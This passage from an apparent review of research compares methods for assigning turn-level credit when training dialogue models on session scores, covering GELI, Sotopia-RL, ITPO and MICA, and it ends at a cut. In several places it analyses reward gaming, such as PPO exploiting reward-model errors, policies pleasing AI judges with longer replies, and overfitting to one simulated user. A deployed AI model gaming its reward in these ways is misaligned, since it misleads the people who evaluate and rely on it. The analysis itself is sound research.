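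These results don't show that turn-level rewards beat a session-level score, because Lee and colleagues didn't train a model on the undivided rating. They could hardly have done so with these data, since the ratings describe conversations between people and nobody rated a conversation with Llama 2. Besides the rating, GELI uses the listener's facial reaction to each reply, so its lead over the unguided split shows the value of an extra signal at each turn more than the value of dividing the rating well.

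The test also judged single replies to fixed transcripts, so it can't show whether a whole conversation with the GELI model would have gone better. The crowdworkers rated the real speakers' replies too, and thought only 16% of them were likely to make the user feel positive, a lower share than for the original Llama 2. People on video calls often reply with "okay" or "uh huh", which keeps a conversation going but looks dull on a survey form. A test like this therefore favours fuller replies than people normally give.

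### Why the unguided split collapsed towards the mean

Lee and colleagues noticed that the unguided reward model gave nearly every reply a similar score. Its predicted rewards had a variance of 0.023, compared with 0.078 for GELI. On average, it scored replies that made the listener look happy only 0.007 higher than other replies, compared with 0.063 for GELI.

Random sampling explains part of this. Ren and colleagues prove that estimating the sum from K turns adds a penalty to the sum-decomposition loss:

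penalty = (T²/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) × variance of the rewards within the conversation

For a conversation with 100 scored replies, of which the method samples 32, the penalty is about 215 times the variance of the reply scores. Predicting the average rating for every CANDOR conversation gives a squared error of 245. If the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1 point between replies, the penalty would therefore cancel most of the gain from predicting every rating perfectly. A variance of 0.023 adds a penalty of only about 5. When the method samples one reply (K = 1), the penalty is so strong that the best solution gives each reply an equal share of its conversation's score, averaged over the conversations where that reply appears.

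Ren and colleagues regard the penalty as useful because there are far fewer scores than steps, so many useless splits fit the data. Favouring smooth splits helped in their simulated robot tasks. A robot's progress may well accumulate smoothly from step to step, but in a conversation one remark can matter more than the fifty around it.

The penalty is probably not the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues also tried K = 160, which reduces or removes the penalty, but the gap between replies that did and didn't make the listener look happy hardly changed, and the prediction error rose slightly, from 172 to 188. The training data were also limited, with 500 ratings for roughly 30,000 replies, or one for every 60. About three quarters of all ratings were 70 or higher out of 100. When most conversations get similar ratings, an equal split already predicts them fairly well, and comparing conversations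 reveals little about individual replies.

A flat reward should leave a policy roughly unchanged, so it doesn't explain the damage to Llama 2 on its own. Training used score normalisation, which magnifies small differences between rewards, much as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation. If those differences were mostly errors, PPO would have trained the policy to exploit them.

### A language model divides the rating

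A language model can read the conversation and judge which replies mattered, which a fit to the total scores can't do. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called LLM-GELI, which gave OpenAI's o3-mini a CANDOR transcript and the listener's final rating. It prompted o3-mini to assign each of the speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero share of the rating, with the shares adding up to the whole. A small reward model then learned to predict these shares from the text, and PPO trained Llama 2 on the predicted shares as before.

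A second version added descriptions of the listener's behaviour, such as pitch, gaze, nodding, smiling and facial emotion, to the transcript. This could considerably change how the score was split. When one speaker asked whether the other had finished college, the text-only version gave the question a neutral or slightly positive share, but the version with nonverbal cues gave it a clearly negative share, perhaps because the listener looked uncomfortable.

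The human evaluation used 150 dialogue histories from CANDOR. The figures are again percentages of replies that met each criterion.

| Criterion | Llama 2 | Unguided split | GELI | LLM-GELI, text only | LLM-GELI, nonverbal cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection | 20.7 | 2.7 | 27.0 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Likely to make the user feel positive | 22.0 | 2.0 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 23.3 |
| Interesting | 8.7 | 2.7 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
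| Would talk to this chatbot again | 16.3 | 2.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Made sense | 94.3 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 |

The comparison between the unguided split and text-only LLM-GELI is the most informative, because both start from the same ratings and transcripts. The unguided split badly damaged the dialogue model, whereas using a language model to judge which replies mattered improved it somewhat. In one sample, a user explained that the police had written to them about their daughter's truancy, and the model trained on the unguided split answered, "Absolutely, I, totally, you, like, totally, agree with you, man."

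GELI and the two versions of LLM-GELI are within a few points of each other on most criteria, too close to rank with confidence. LLM-GELI's clearer advantages are that its replies made sense more often than GELI's and that nobody had to write a rule for turning facial expressions into rewards. The text-only version did not carry over to the GPT-3.5 dialogues, where workers would talk to it again in 3.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for Llama 2 and 6.3% for the version with nonverbal cues. (The 2024 study's figure for Llama 2 on the same source was 66%, so the two groups of workers must have applied very different standards.)

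Both studies trained each model only once, so their error ranges reflect differences between groups of test samples, not between training runs. A method may therefore look good or bad because of chance in a single run. Lee and colleagues also warn that small changes to the prompt can considerably change how o3-mini divides the score.

A transcript may not contain enough information to divide the rating correctly, however good the language model is. Zhang proves that when something hidden influenced the choice of reply, the text, the reply and the outcome may not be enough to determine even whether a turn's credit is positive or negative. On a video call, for example, people choose their words partly based on the other person's face. Suppose a speaker jokes only when the listener already looks relaxed, and those calls go well. The transcripts would be the same whether the jokes helped or the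 listeners would have enjoyed the call anyway. Adding nonverbal cues supplies some of the missing information. A chatbot that reads only text has less of this problem in its own conversations, because its replies can't depend on the other person's face.

### Sotopia-RL: four ways to spread a score

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to social role-play. In its test environment, SOTOPIA, two language models play characters with private goals. In one scene, a character tries to persuade a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. After the conversation, GPT-4o scores how far each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and gives separate scores for six other qualities, including how the relationship changed and what the character learned.

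Training has four steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 training scenarios.
2. GPT-4o reads each finished conversation and rates how much every utterance contributed to the outcome.
3. A reward model learns to predict the resulting rewards from the conversation up to that utterance.
4. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, first imitates GPT-4o's conversations. GRPO then samples 16 replies to the same history, scores them with the reward model, and trains the policy on the comparison.

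Because all 16 replies answer the same message, the last step avoids the problem of comparing replies from conversations that have already diverged.

The reward for utterance t is

r_t = G × A_t

where G is the final goal score and A_t, between 0 and 1, is GPT-4o's rating of the utterance's importance. Yu and colleagues call this direct attribution and compare it with three other ways of spreading the score. The table applies each to a made-up conversation with G = 9 and four utterances of importance 0, 1/3, 1 and 2/3. The last column gives the goal score that the trained policy achieved on SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as its partner.

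| Method | Rule | Rewards in the example | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every utterance gets G | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |
| Singular | The most critical utterance gets G, the others 0 | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 6.64 |
| Scaled | Utterances share G in proportion to importance | 0, 1.5, 4.5, 3 | 6.74 |
| Direct | Each utterance gets G times its importance | 0, 3, 9, 6 | 7.21 |

Only direct attribution improved on the imitation-trained model, which scored 6.76 before any reinforcement learning. Uniform rewards made the model much worse. In singular attribution, GPT-4o picks the utterance with the greatest impact, good or bad, so a blunder can receive the full reward.

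Only the scaled rewards are a true split, since they add up to 9, while the direct rewards in the example add up to 18. This does no harm here, because GRPO compares alternative replies at one point and never adds rewards over a conversation. Direct attribution may even help, because later utterances don't reduce an earlier one's reward. Under scaled attribution, an utterance gets a smaller reward if the character makes other important points later, which the reward model doesn't have access to when it scores the utterance.

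The poor result for uniform rewards doesn't show how GRPO would have done with an ordinary session-level score, because the policy never trained on scores for its own complete conversations. Instead, a reward model was trained on GPT-4o's conversations to predict the final score from the history and one reply. In principle, that prediction is Q(h, y), and subtracting the group's average gives an estimate of the advantage, which is a sound training signal. But final scores probably depend more on the scenario and the partner than on any one reply, so a model fitted to conversations from 100 scenarios could predict them reasonably well while learning almost nothing about replies. The gap between 5.61 and 7.21 shows only that the importance ratings made the reward model far more useful.

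GPT-4o's importance ratings agree fairly well with people's. Four annotators rated every utterance in 20 conversations, and their ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with each other and 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's. The annotators agreed with each other much more than the *DistressBench* clinicians did on whether a crisis reply was safe, but their task was easier because they judged which utterances helped a character reach a stated goal and could read how the conversation ended.

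### Labels made with and without hindsight

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the judge needs access to the end of the conversation. GPT-4o labelled each utterance using either the full conversation or only what came before it. They then trained the reward model and policy the same way in both cases. The policy scored 7.81 with labels based on the full conversation and 6.69 with labels based only on earlier turns, slightly below the 6.76 of the imitation-trained model.

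This is the clearest result in the study, because the judge and the rest of the training stayed the same. It supports Lang and colleagues' argument that a rater can't properly judge a reply's value before seeing what follows. It also means that turn-level rewards can be useless if the judge scores each turn as it happens, which is the cheapest way to collect them. A judge labeling in hindsight can use both the later messages and the final result, and the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

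The trained reward model also has to predict the hindsight label from only the conversation so far, as an experienced negotiator might recognise a promising offer before the other side answers. When a reply's later effects vary too much to predict, the model can only learn their average.

### Averaging goal, relationship and knowledge

The score of 7.81 comes from a reward that covers the relationship and gaining knowledge as well as the goal. GPT-4o rates how much each utterance contributed to each of the three. Yu and colleagues put the three rewards on a common scale and average them. The reward model learns only this average, so the policy trains on one number per reply rather than a separate number for each quality. A reply that harms the relationship can therefore make up for it by advancing the goal.

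The common scale may have an unintended effect. The formula subtracts the lowest reward for a quality and divides by the range:

normalised reward = (r_t − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the lowest and highest rewards come from the same conversation, as the notation suggests, the final score G cancels out. For example, direct rewards of 0, 3, 9 and 6 (G = 9) and of 0, 1, 3 and 2 (G = 3) both become 0, 1/3, 1 and 2/3. The key utterance in a failed conversation would then get the same reward as the key utterance in a successful one, and rewards would reflect only GPT-4o's view of what mattered. If the lowest and highest come from the whole dataset, the final score still affects the reward.

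The next table gives goal scores on the hard scenarios and on all 90, for policies trained with different qualities in the reward.

| Qualities in the reward | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7.21 | 8.11 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 8.33 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 7.76 |
| All three, equal weights | 7.81 | 8.57 |
| All three, one of them counted double | 7.05 to 7.41 | 8.12 to 8.45 |
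| All three plus believability | 6.30 | 7.11 |

Rewarding only the relationship improved the goal score as much as rewarding the goal itself, so the qualities overlap heavily in this environment. Yu and colleagues suggest that combining the three noisy labels makes the reward model more robust, because their average varies less than each label does. That would make the reward more precise without requiring the policy to learn three separate skills.

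The gain from averaging seems fragile. Doubling any one weight removed most of it on the hard scenarios, where the three reweighted versions averaged 7.24, about the same as the goal alone. There is no obvious reason why equal weights should be so much better than weights of 2, 1 and 1, so part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. Across all scenarios, the reweighted versions still beat the goal alone by 0.2 on average, so a smaller benefit seems plausible.

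Yu and colleagues also used the reward models without any further training, to pick the best of several replies from the imitation-trained model. On the hard scenarios, the reward model trained on the three-way average gave a goal score of 6.85, below 6.97 for direct goal rewards and 7.20 for scaled ones. If averaging produced a better reward model, that model should have done well here too.

The combined policy also got worse at keeping secrets, a quality its reward did not include. SOTOPIA deducts up to 10 points when a character reveals its secrets. Over all scenarios, the average deduction was 0.61 for the combined policy and 0.06 for the goal-only one, and it reached 1.31 with one of the unequal weightings. Perhaps a reward for exchanging knowledge encourages characters to reveal their secrets. The average over all seven qualities still rose, from 3.80 to 3.94, so that figure alone would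 not have revealed the problem.

### What people thought of the combined policy

Four annotators scored conversations from the hard scenarios for goal achievement, without knowing which model had taken part. Sotopia-π, the earlier method in the table, trains on a model's own highly rated conversations.

| Policy | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Direct attribution, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
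| Direct attribution, three qualities | 7.81 | 5.89 |

GPT-4o and the annotators gave the goal-only policy similar gains over Sotopia-π, 0.37 and 0.39 respectively. But GPT-4o scored the three-quality policy 0.60 above the goal-only one, while the annotators scored it only 0.09 above.

The human sample is too small to show that the extra benefit wasn't real. The annotators scored 28 conversations per policy, while GPT-4o's averages match those for the full set of 140. If scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 28 has a standard error of about 0.53, so the human result is compatible with both no gain and a gain of 0.60. With this much error, the agreement on the goal-only policy may also be partly luck.

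Yu and colleagues argue that the policy was not exploiting quirks of one judge, because four other AI judges also preferred the three-quality version, by 0.56 to 0.90 points. That rules out a preference peculiar to GPT-4o, but AI judges could still share a preference. The three-quality policy averaged 77 words per utterance, compared with 52 for the goal-only policy and 37 for the imitation-trained model. In *DistressBench*, AI judges tended to give longer replies higher marks. Comparing replies of similar length, or having humans score the full set of conversations, would help settle whether the extra 0.60 is real.

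### Inferring turn rewards from outcomes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, returned to splitting the score without a judge. Their method, ITPO, needs no labels for turns, only the final score of each conversation. It does train a second network, which starts as a copy of the policy and acts as an implicit reward model. The reward for a reply compares the probability that this network gives the reply with the probability under a fixed reference model:

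r_t = β × log( π_φ(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t) )

The reward is positive if training on outcomes has made the reply more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The constant β sets the scale of the reward. To train the network, ITPO adds up the rewards for a conversation, converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and compares it with the actual outcome. This is also sum decomposition, but it uses a loss suited to outcomes between 0 and 1 instead of the squared error.

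The scale of these rewards drifts during training, so a second version, Norm-ITPO, uses them only to set each turn's share of the actual score R:

share of turn t = exp(r_t / η) / (exp(r_1 / η) + … + exp(r_T / η))

Suppose two turns have rewards of 1.5 and −0.5, and R is 0.8. With η = 1, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the turns receive about 0.70 and 0.10. A small η gives nearly all of R to one turn, and a large η approaches an even split. The amounts the turns receive always add up to R, and none is negative. If a conversation fails completely, every turn gets zero, including the good ones.

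Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simulated users: tutoring a student who reveals a maths problem bit by bit, drafting a document for someone with a particular text in mind, and questioning a patient before making a diagnosis. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with PPO, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO uses the average score of the other conversations in the group as its baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the scores with GRPO and RLOO on a scale of 0 to 100.

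| Task and algorithm | Shared score | Random split | AI judge's split | ITPO | Norm-ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, GRPO | 26.4 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| Tutoring, RLOO | 29.1 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| Writing, GRPO | 39.3 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.6 | 42.8 |
| Writing, RLOO | 37.4 | 37.8 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| Medical, GRPO | 66.4 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 71.7 |
| Medical, RLOO | 65.1 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 69.2 |

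This experiment includes the comparison missing from GELI and Sotopia-RL. In the "shared score" column, every turn gets the outcome of the policy's own conversation, as in ordinary GRPO. Norm-ITPO beat the shared score in all six settings, by 3.4 to 7.5 points. With PPO, its lead over training on the undivided outcome was 0.3 points in tutoring, 4.6 in writing and 4.0 in the medical task. All of these comparisons use the same kind of outcome score, and splitting it adds no new information about the conversations, so the gain must come from better credit assignment. This fits the theory that totals can be enough if an algorithm uses them well. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated training runs, but a lead in all nine settings is unlikely to be luck.

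Giving each turn its own score didn't help by itself. Splitting the score randomly over the turns did about as well as using the shared score in tutoring and writing, and worse in the medical task. A method that keeps a separate reward for every token scored 56.4 in the medical task with GRPO, 10 points below training with the shared score. Wang and colleagues found that token rewards fluctuated from one training step to the next, while their sums over a turn settled quickly. The AI judge's split helped clearly in writing and gave mixed results in the other tasks, but the judge was a 14-billion-parameter model, far weaker than the best current judges.

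The inferred rewards also often matched human judgment. Three experts agreed on the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. ITPO's rewards matched 47 of these 64 choices and Norm-ITPO's matched 48, compared with 16 expected by chance and 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. In one tutoring conversation, the reply that cleared up an ambiguity at the start had the highest reward from training step 20 onwards.

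Several differences could explain why this split worked and the unguided split of CANDOR ratings failed. ITPO's conversations have at most five or six turns, so each score covers far fewer replies. The policy also holds several conversations about the same problem, which makes it easier to see what separates good outcomes from bad ones. Every round adds new conversations that show how the current policy behaves. A correct answer or diagnosis is also a much clearer outcome than how positive someone felt after half an hour of casual conversation.

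Emotional support conversations have no correct answers to check against, so people or an AI judge would score each session, and ITPO would spread any bias in those scores over the turns. *MICA* relies less on a final score because it measures the simulated user's state after every reply.

A model can also learn from a single conversation score without splitting it explicitly. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained negotiation policies on the final outcome, without any guidance on strategy. The final reward improved in all six of its negotiation environments, and the policies reached acceptable deals sooner. In a simulated job interview, they learned to concede on the contested issue while holding firm on the other terms. A version that treated each turn as a separate problem improved in some environments but did worse than the full method. Credit assignment over several turns therefore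 mattered there too, although individual turns were not scored.

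## Turn-by-turn rewards from a simulated user's changing state

A simulated user reacts to every reply, so a developer can record the user's mood after each turn instead of dividing up a final score afterwards. Some researchers train on the user's mood at the end of the conversation, some score a reply by simulating what follows it, and some reward each reply for the change in mood it causes. Two experiments compare the last approach directly with a single score per conversation.

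### RLVER: the user's mood at the end

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds on a simulated user from an earlier test called SAGE. The user has a persona, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, a language model reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward for the whole conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100.

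Training on 500 scenarios raised the SAGE test score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 with PPO and to 72.0 with GRPO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 82.4. PPO training also cut the share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 from 76% to 9%. Both trained models wrote out their reasoning before each reply. Without that step, PPO reached 61.7 and GRPO 68.3.

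A small model can therefore learn a lot from a single score per conversation, at least about pleasing this simulated user. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether finer feedback would improve on that.

### RLFF-ESC: simulating what a reply leads to

Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs*, proposed a method called RLFF-ESC that scores single replies by their consequences. It starts from a point in a recorded conversation and samples four possible replies. After each one, the dialogue model and a simulated user continue the conversation until an AI judge considers the user's problem solved or the conversation reaches eight turns. The reply's score is

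score = (judge's final rating + 1 / number of turns) / 2

The judge's rating runs from −1 (significantly worse) to 1 (significantly better). A reply that leads to a rating of 0.8 in four turns scores 0.53, and one that takes eight turns to reach the same rating scores 0.46.

This estimates Q(h, y), the expected final score after a reply, from one simulated continuation instead of an average over many. A single continuation may go well or badly by chance, so Yang and colleagues turned the scores into yes-or-no labels and trained a small reward model to predict the label from the conversation and the reply, which smooths out some of the noise. GRPO then used the reward model's predictions to compare four replies to the same history.

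Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved the simulated user's problem in 26.5% of test conversations based on ESConv. After training, with the same prompt, it solved 41.5%, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. The gain depended heavily on how simulated outcomes were converted into rewards. When the reward model learned to rank replies instead of classifying them, the success rate was 26.9%, almost the same as before training.

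Three annotators with a background in psychology also compared replies in 100 dialogues. They preferred RLFF-ESC's replies to those of the strongest baseline, a prompting method that uses feedback from simulated conversations, 74% of the time. But Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on one score per conversation, so their results don't show whether scoring each reply was better than scoring whole conversations.

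### The user's state in MICA

*MICA* includes that comparison. Zhang and colleagues, who first released the method as MAPO, adapted its training environment from a test that the same company, NatureSelect, had developed. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which a language model plays a user with a detailed life story, a current crisis and particular emotional needs. A second model judges each reply, and a third steers the conversation, for example by deciding when the user reveals a memory.

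Before the conversation starts, the judge reads the user's profile and rates nine features from 0 to 3. Three features relate to each of the user's needs, which are cognitive, affective and proactive empathy (roughly, being understood, being comforted and being encouraged to act). The features include how complex the situation is, how deeply the user hides their feelings, and how much each need matters to them. The weighted points for these features add up to at most 21 for the cognitive need and 27 for each of the other two.

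After each reply, the judge marks progress and harm separately for each need. Ordinary progress, such as accurately naming a feeling the user has expressed, earns 1 point, and rarer progress, such as recognising a feeling they haven't expressed, earns 3. A hollow or badly pitched reply loses 2 points, and a severe failure loses 4 on the cognitive need or 5 on either of the others. Harm loses more points than equivalent progress earns because it also makes the user less willing to open up later. The designers chose these values, so the reward depends on their judgement of how much progress offsets a given harm.

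If d_t is the distance √(x² + y² + z²) of the three needs from zero after turn t, the reward is

r_t = d_(t−1) − d_t

The distance formula gives more credit for progress on the greatest need. Suppose the affective need stands at 7 and the other two, including the cognitive need, stand at 4, for a distance of 9. One point of progress on the affective need shortens the distance by 0.75, while one point on the cognitive need shortens it by 0.40.

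### A three-turn example

In this example, the user whose presentation went badly starts with needs at 4, 7 and 4. The policy holds two conversations with them, opening one with a question and the other with tips. The table uses made-up judgements on EMPA's point scale, and the returns use *MICA*'s discount of γ = 0.95.

| Opening | Turn | Reply | Needs afterwards | Distance | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
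| Question | 1 | Asks what happened | 4, 7, 4 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Question | 2 | Recognises an unspoken humiliation | 3, 4, 4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Question | 3 | Praises the user for talking about it | 3, 4, 3 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tips | 1 | Suggests rehearsing aloud | 4, 7, 3 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Tips | 2 | Jokes about the talk | 4, 9, 3 | 10.3 | −1.7 | 0.7 |
| Tips | 3 | Recognises an unspoken humiliation | 4, 6, 3 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

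Without the discount, the rewards of a conversation add up to its starting distance minus its final distance, because everything in between cancels:

(d_0 − d_1) + (d_1 − d_2) + (d_2 − d_3) = d_0 − d_3

In each conversation, the turn rewards add up to the user's final score minus their starting score. In the first, 0.0 + 2.6 + 0.6 = 3.2, which is 9.0 − 5.8. In the second, 0.4 − 1.7 + 2.5 = 1.2, which is 9.0 − 7.8. A policy therefore can't raise its total by upsetting the user and then consoling them.

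The reward takes its form from potential-based reward shaping, which adds the change in a potential function Φ to an existing reward. *MICA* in effect sets Φ to minus the distance, but has no other reward to add the change to. The changes add up to the user's overall improvement, which varies with the final distance and is what the policy is supposed to maximise. The proof that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged therefore offers little reassurance here, and the method is limited by the quality of its distance measure.

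The discount also prevents exact cancellation. With T turns, the return from the first turn is

R_1 = d_0 − (1 − γ) × (d_1 + γ d_2 + … + γ^(T−2) d_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1) d_T

The middle term is a small penalty for every turn the user stays in distress, so the policy gets more reward for relieving distress early. It can also gain slightly from comfort that wears off. Shortening the distance by 2 at one turn and lengthening it by 2 at the next gives a net reward of 2 − 0.95 × 2, or 0.1. A gain this small is probably harmless, and the standard discounted form of shaping avoids it by multiplying the later Φ by γ.

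### Two ways to compare a turn

Zhang and colleagues compute two advantages from these numbers. They compare each return with the returns at the same turn number in other conversations about the same scenario, because typical returns change as a conversation goes on. They compare each immediate reward with the rewards from every turn in the group of conversations, because immediate rewards show no such trend. They normalise both as GRPO does, and *MICA*'s advantage is the average of the two results.

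| Opening | Turn | From returns | From immediate rewards | *MICA* | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | +1.00 | −0.49 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| Question | 2 | +1.00 | +1.27 | +1.13 | +1.00 |
| Question | 3 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.55 | +1.00 |
| Tips | 1 | −1.00 | −0.22 | −0.61 | −1.00 |
| Tips | 2 | −1.00 | −1.64 | −1.32 | −1.00 |
| Tips | 3 | +1.00 | +1.19 | +1.10 | −1.00 |

(With only two conversations, the comparison of returns always gives +1 and −1. The experiments used four.)

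The opening question didn't improve the user's state, and its immediate reward was lower than that of the tips, but it still gets a positive advantage because of what it led to. The last reply in the second conversation also gets a positive advantage, although that conversation went worse overall. GRPO would discourage that reply as strongly as the joke before it.

The example also shows a weakness. The praise in the first conversation helped a little but gets a negative advantage, because the third reply in the other conversation helped more. That reply had more room to help, since the joke had just made the user feel worse. Zhang and colleagues accept such uneven comparisons to avoid simulating a separate set of continuations for every situation.

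### The same measurements with different credit

For the GRPO comparison, Zhang and colleagues summed the same turn-by-turn rewards and gave GRPO the total for each conversation. All four conversations in a group start with the user equally far from having their needs met, so the total ranks them by how close the user ended up. GRPO thus trained on the user's final state, much as *RLVER* did. Both methods used the same starting model, prompts, simulated user, judge and number of conversations, so the experiment varies how the algorithm assigns credit but not what the judge measures.

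The table shows EMPA test scores averaged over three random seeds. The third column of scores comes from REINFORCE++, a similar algorithm that used each turn's immediate reward without the turn's later effects.

| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO, summed rewards | Immediate rewards only | *MICA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
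| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

*MICA* beat GRPO by 30 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 to 12 points with the other models. The standard deviations are all 2 points or less, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The test has 30 scenarios, and the 32B model passed 19 of them before training, 21 after GRPO and about 26 after *MICA*.

Immediate rewards alone produced about three quarters of *MICA*'s lead over GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B and roughly half of it with the other models. The choice of algorithm explains little of this, because REINFORCE++ did about as well as GRPO when both received summed rewards. Much of the benefit therefore came from feedback that identified which replies helped immediately.

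The evidence that delayed effects also matter is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.2 when trained on a mixture of returns and immediate rewards, 54.5 on returns alone, and 50.8 on immediate rewards alone. But with immediate rewards alone, the model passed 6.0 scenarios in that comparison and 8.0 in a separate set of five trials, while with the mixture it passed about 9 in both. Variation between trials might explain much of the mixture's lead.

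*MICA* also depends on rewarding the change in distance. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for the distance itself, comparing each turn with the whole group, the model scored 18.2 instead of 38.5. This approach rated a good reply to a badly upset user below a poor reply to a contented one.

Training was short: two passes over 727 scenarios in batches of 16 or 32, or roughly 45 to 90 updates. GRPO might have closed some of the gap with more updates, which would fit the theorem that totals can be enough for a learner that uses them well. But for a developer who pays for every simulated conversation, a large lead after 90 updates is valuable even if it would eventually shrink.

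The table's baseline for an untrained Qwen3-32B is puzzling, because *MICA* reports 68.9 while *EMPA*'s own ranking lists 14.8. The two papers' figures for Qwen3-8B are close (12.2 and 13.3), and those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are identical. Different settings for the 32B model, such as whether it reasons before replying, might explain the gap. The comparison between training methods should still hold, since Zhang and colleagues ran the 32B model themselves in every condition. The claim that training brought it close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 85.1, is less secure.

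### Other judges and other tests

A policy could score well because it has adapted to the quirks of the judge used in its training. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with three different judges and the same simulated user. The final EMPA scores hardly changed, ranging from 56.8 to 59.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 83.4 to 84.2 for Qwen3-32B. None of the three was the test's own judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

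The judges gave rewards of different sizes but mostly agreed on direction. When they scored the same replies, the average cosine similarity between their three-part scores was at least 0.78, where 1 means two judges always reported the same mix of progress and harm. Uniform strictness doesn't affect the advantages, so agreement on direction matters most for training. But all three judges followed the same rubric, so swapping judges couldn't reveal a fault in the rubric.

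Gains were much smaller on tests without the simulated user. On EmoBench, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about emotions, *MICA* raised Qwen2.5-7B from 51.5% to 54.2% and Qwen3-32B from 56.5% to 58.2%. On EQ-Bench, where an AI judge scores role-play and analysis, both models gained less than 2 points. GRPO changed these scores by less than a point.

A large gain in conversation with little change elsewhere could mean that training taught the policy to pace a conversation, which a multiple-choice question can't test. It could also mean that the policy learned to satisfy EMPA's simulated user in particular. The single-turn tests can't distinguish these explanations.

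### EIBench: adding turn credit to the final score

*EIBench* provides a second comparison, from a different group, using different formulas. It contains 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios of four kinds. The policy has to comfort someone after a setback, hold a boundary when a user pushes against it, repair trust after its own mistake, or build rapport with a stranger.

The simulated user keeps two running numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the policy. Each scenario sets a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure for each number. The final score averages progress on both, so 100 means reaching the good outcome, 0 means no change and −100 means failure. In boundary scenarios, for example, a good outcome is that the user is calmer and still willing to talk, even if unhappy with the refusal.

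Zhu and colleagues extended GRPO to use the changes along the way. The reward for turn t is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. The advantage is

A_t = A_outcome + 15 × (r_t − average r in that conversation)

where A_outcome is GRPO's usual advantage for the final score. Suppose it is +0.5 for a three-turn conversation whose turns earn 0.10, −0.05 and 0.04. The average is 0.03, so the advantages are 1.55, −0.70 and 0.65, and their average is still 0.5. The turn rewards only move credit between replies, while the final score alone decides how well the conversation did as a whole.

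This method has no separate term for delayed effects. A question that changes nothing at first gets less credit than the other turns of a successful conversation, even if the success depended on it. It still shares the credit for the final score, so the policy can learn to ask it.

The table gives *EIBench* scores for Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training.

| Training | All scenarios | Comfort | Boundaries | Repair | Rapport |
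|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.4 | −43.3 | −21.4 | −35.9 | +14.6 |
| Final score only | −4.9 | −6.2 | −16.0 | −14.1 | +22.6 |
| Final score plus turn rewards, without subtracting the average | +10.0 | +23.6 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +14.2 |
| Full method | +22.4 | +43.5 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +37.8 |

The full method gained 45 points, while training on the final score alone gained about 18. As in *MICA*, the simulator already produced the finer measurements, so using them required no extra judge. The version without turn rewards stopped improving after about 80 training steps, which suggests a modestly longer run wouldn't have closed the gap.

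Subtracting the average also made a large difference. Without this step, every reply in a conversation with steady progress gets a bonus on top of the normalised final score, which Zhu and colleagues argue distorts the comparison between conversations. That version's score began to fall during training soon after turning positive. Useful turn-level measurements can therefore lose much of their benefit when a developer combines them badly with the final score.

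### Do the gains survive a different simulator?

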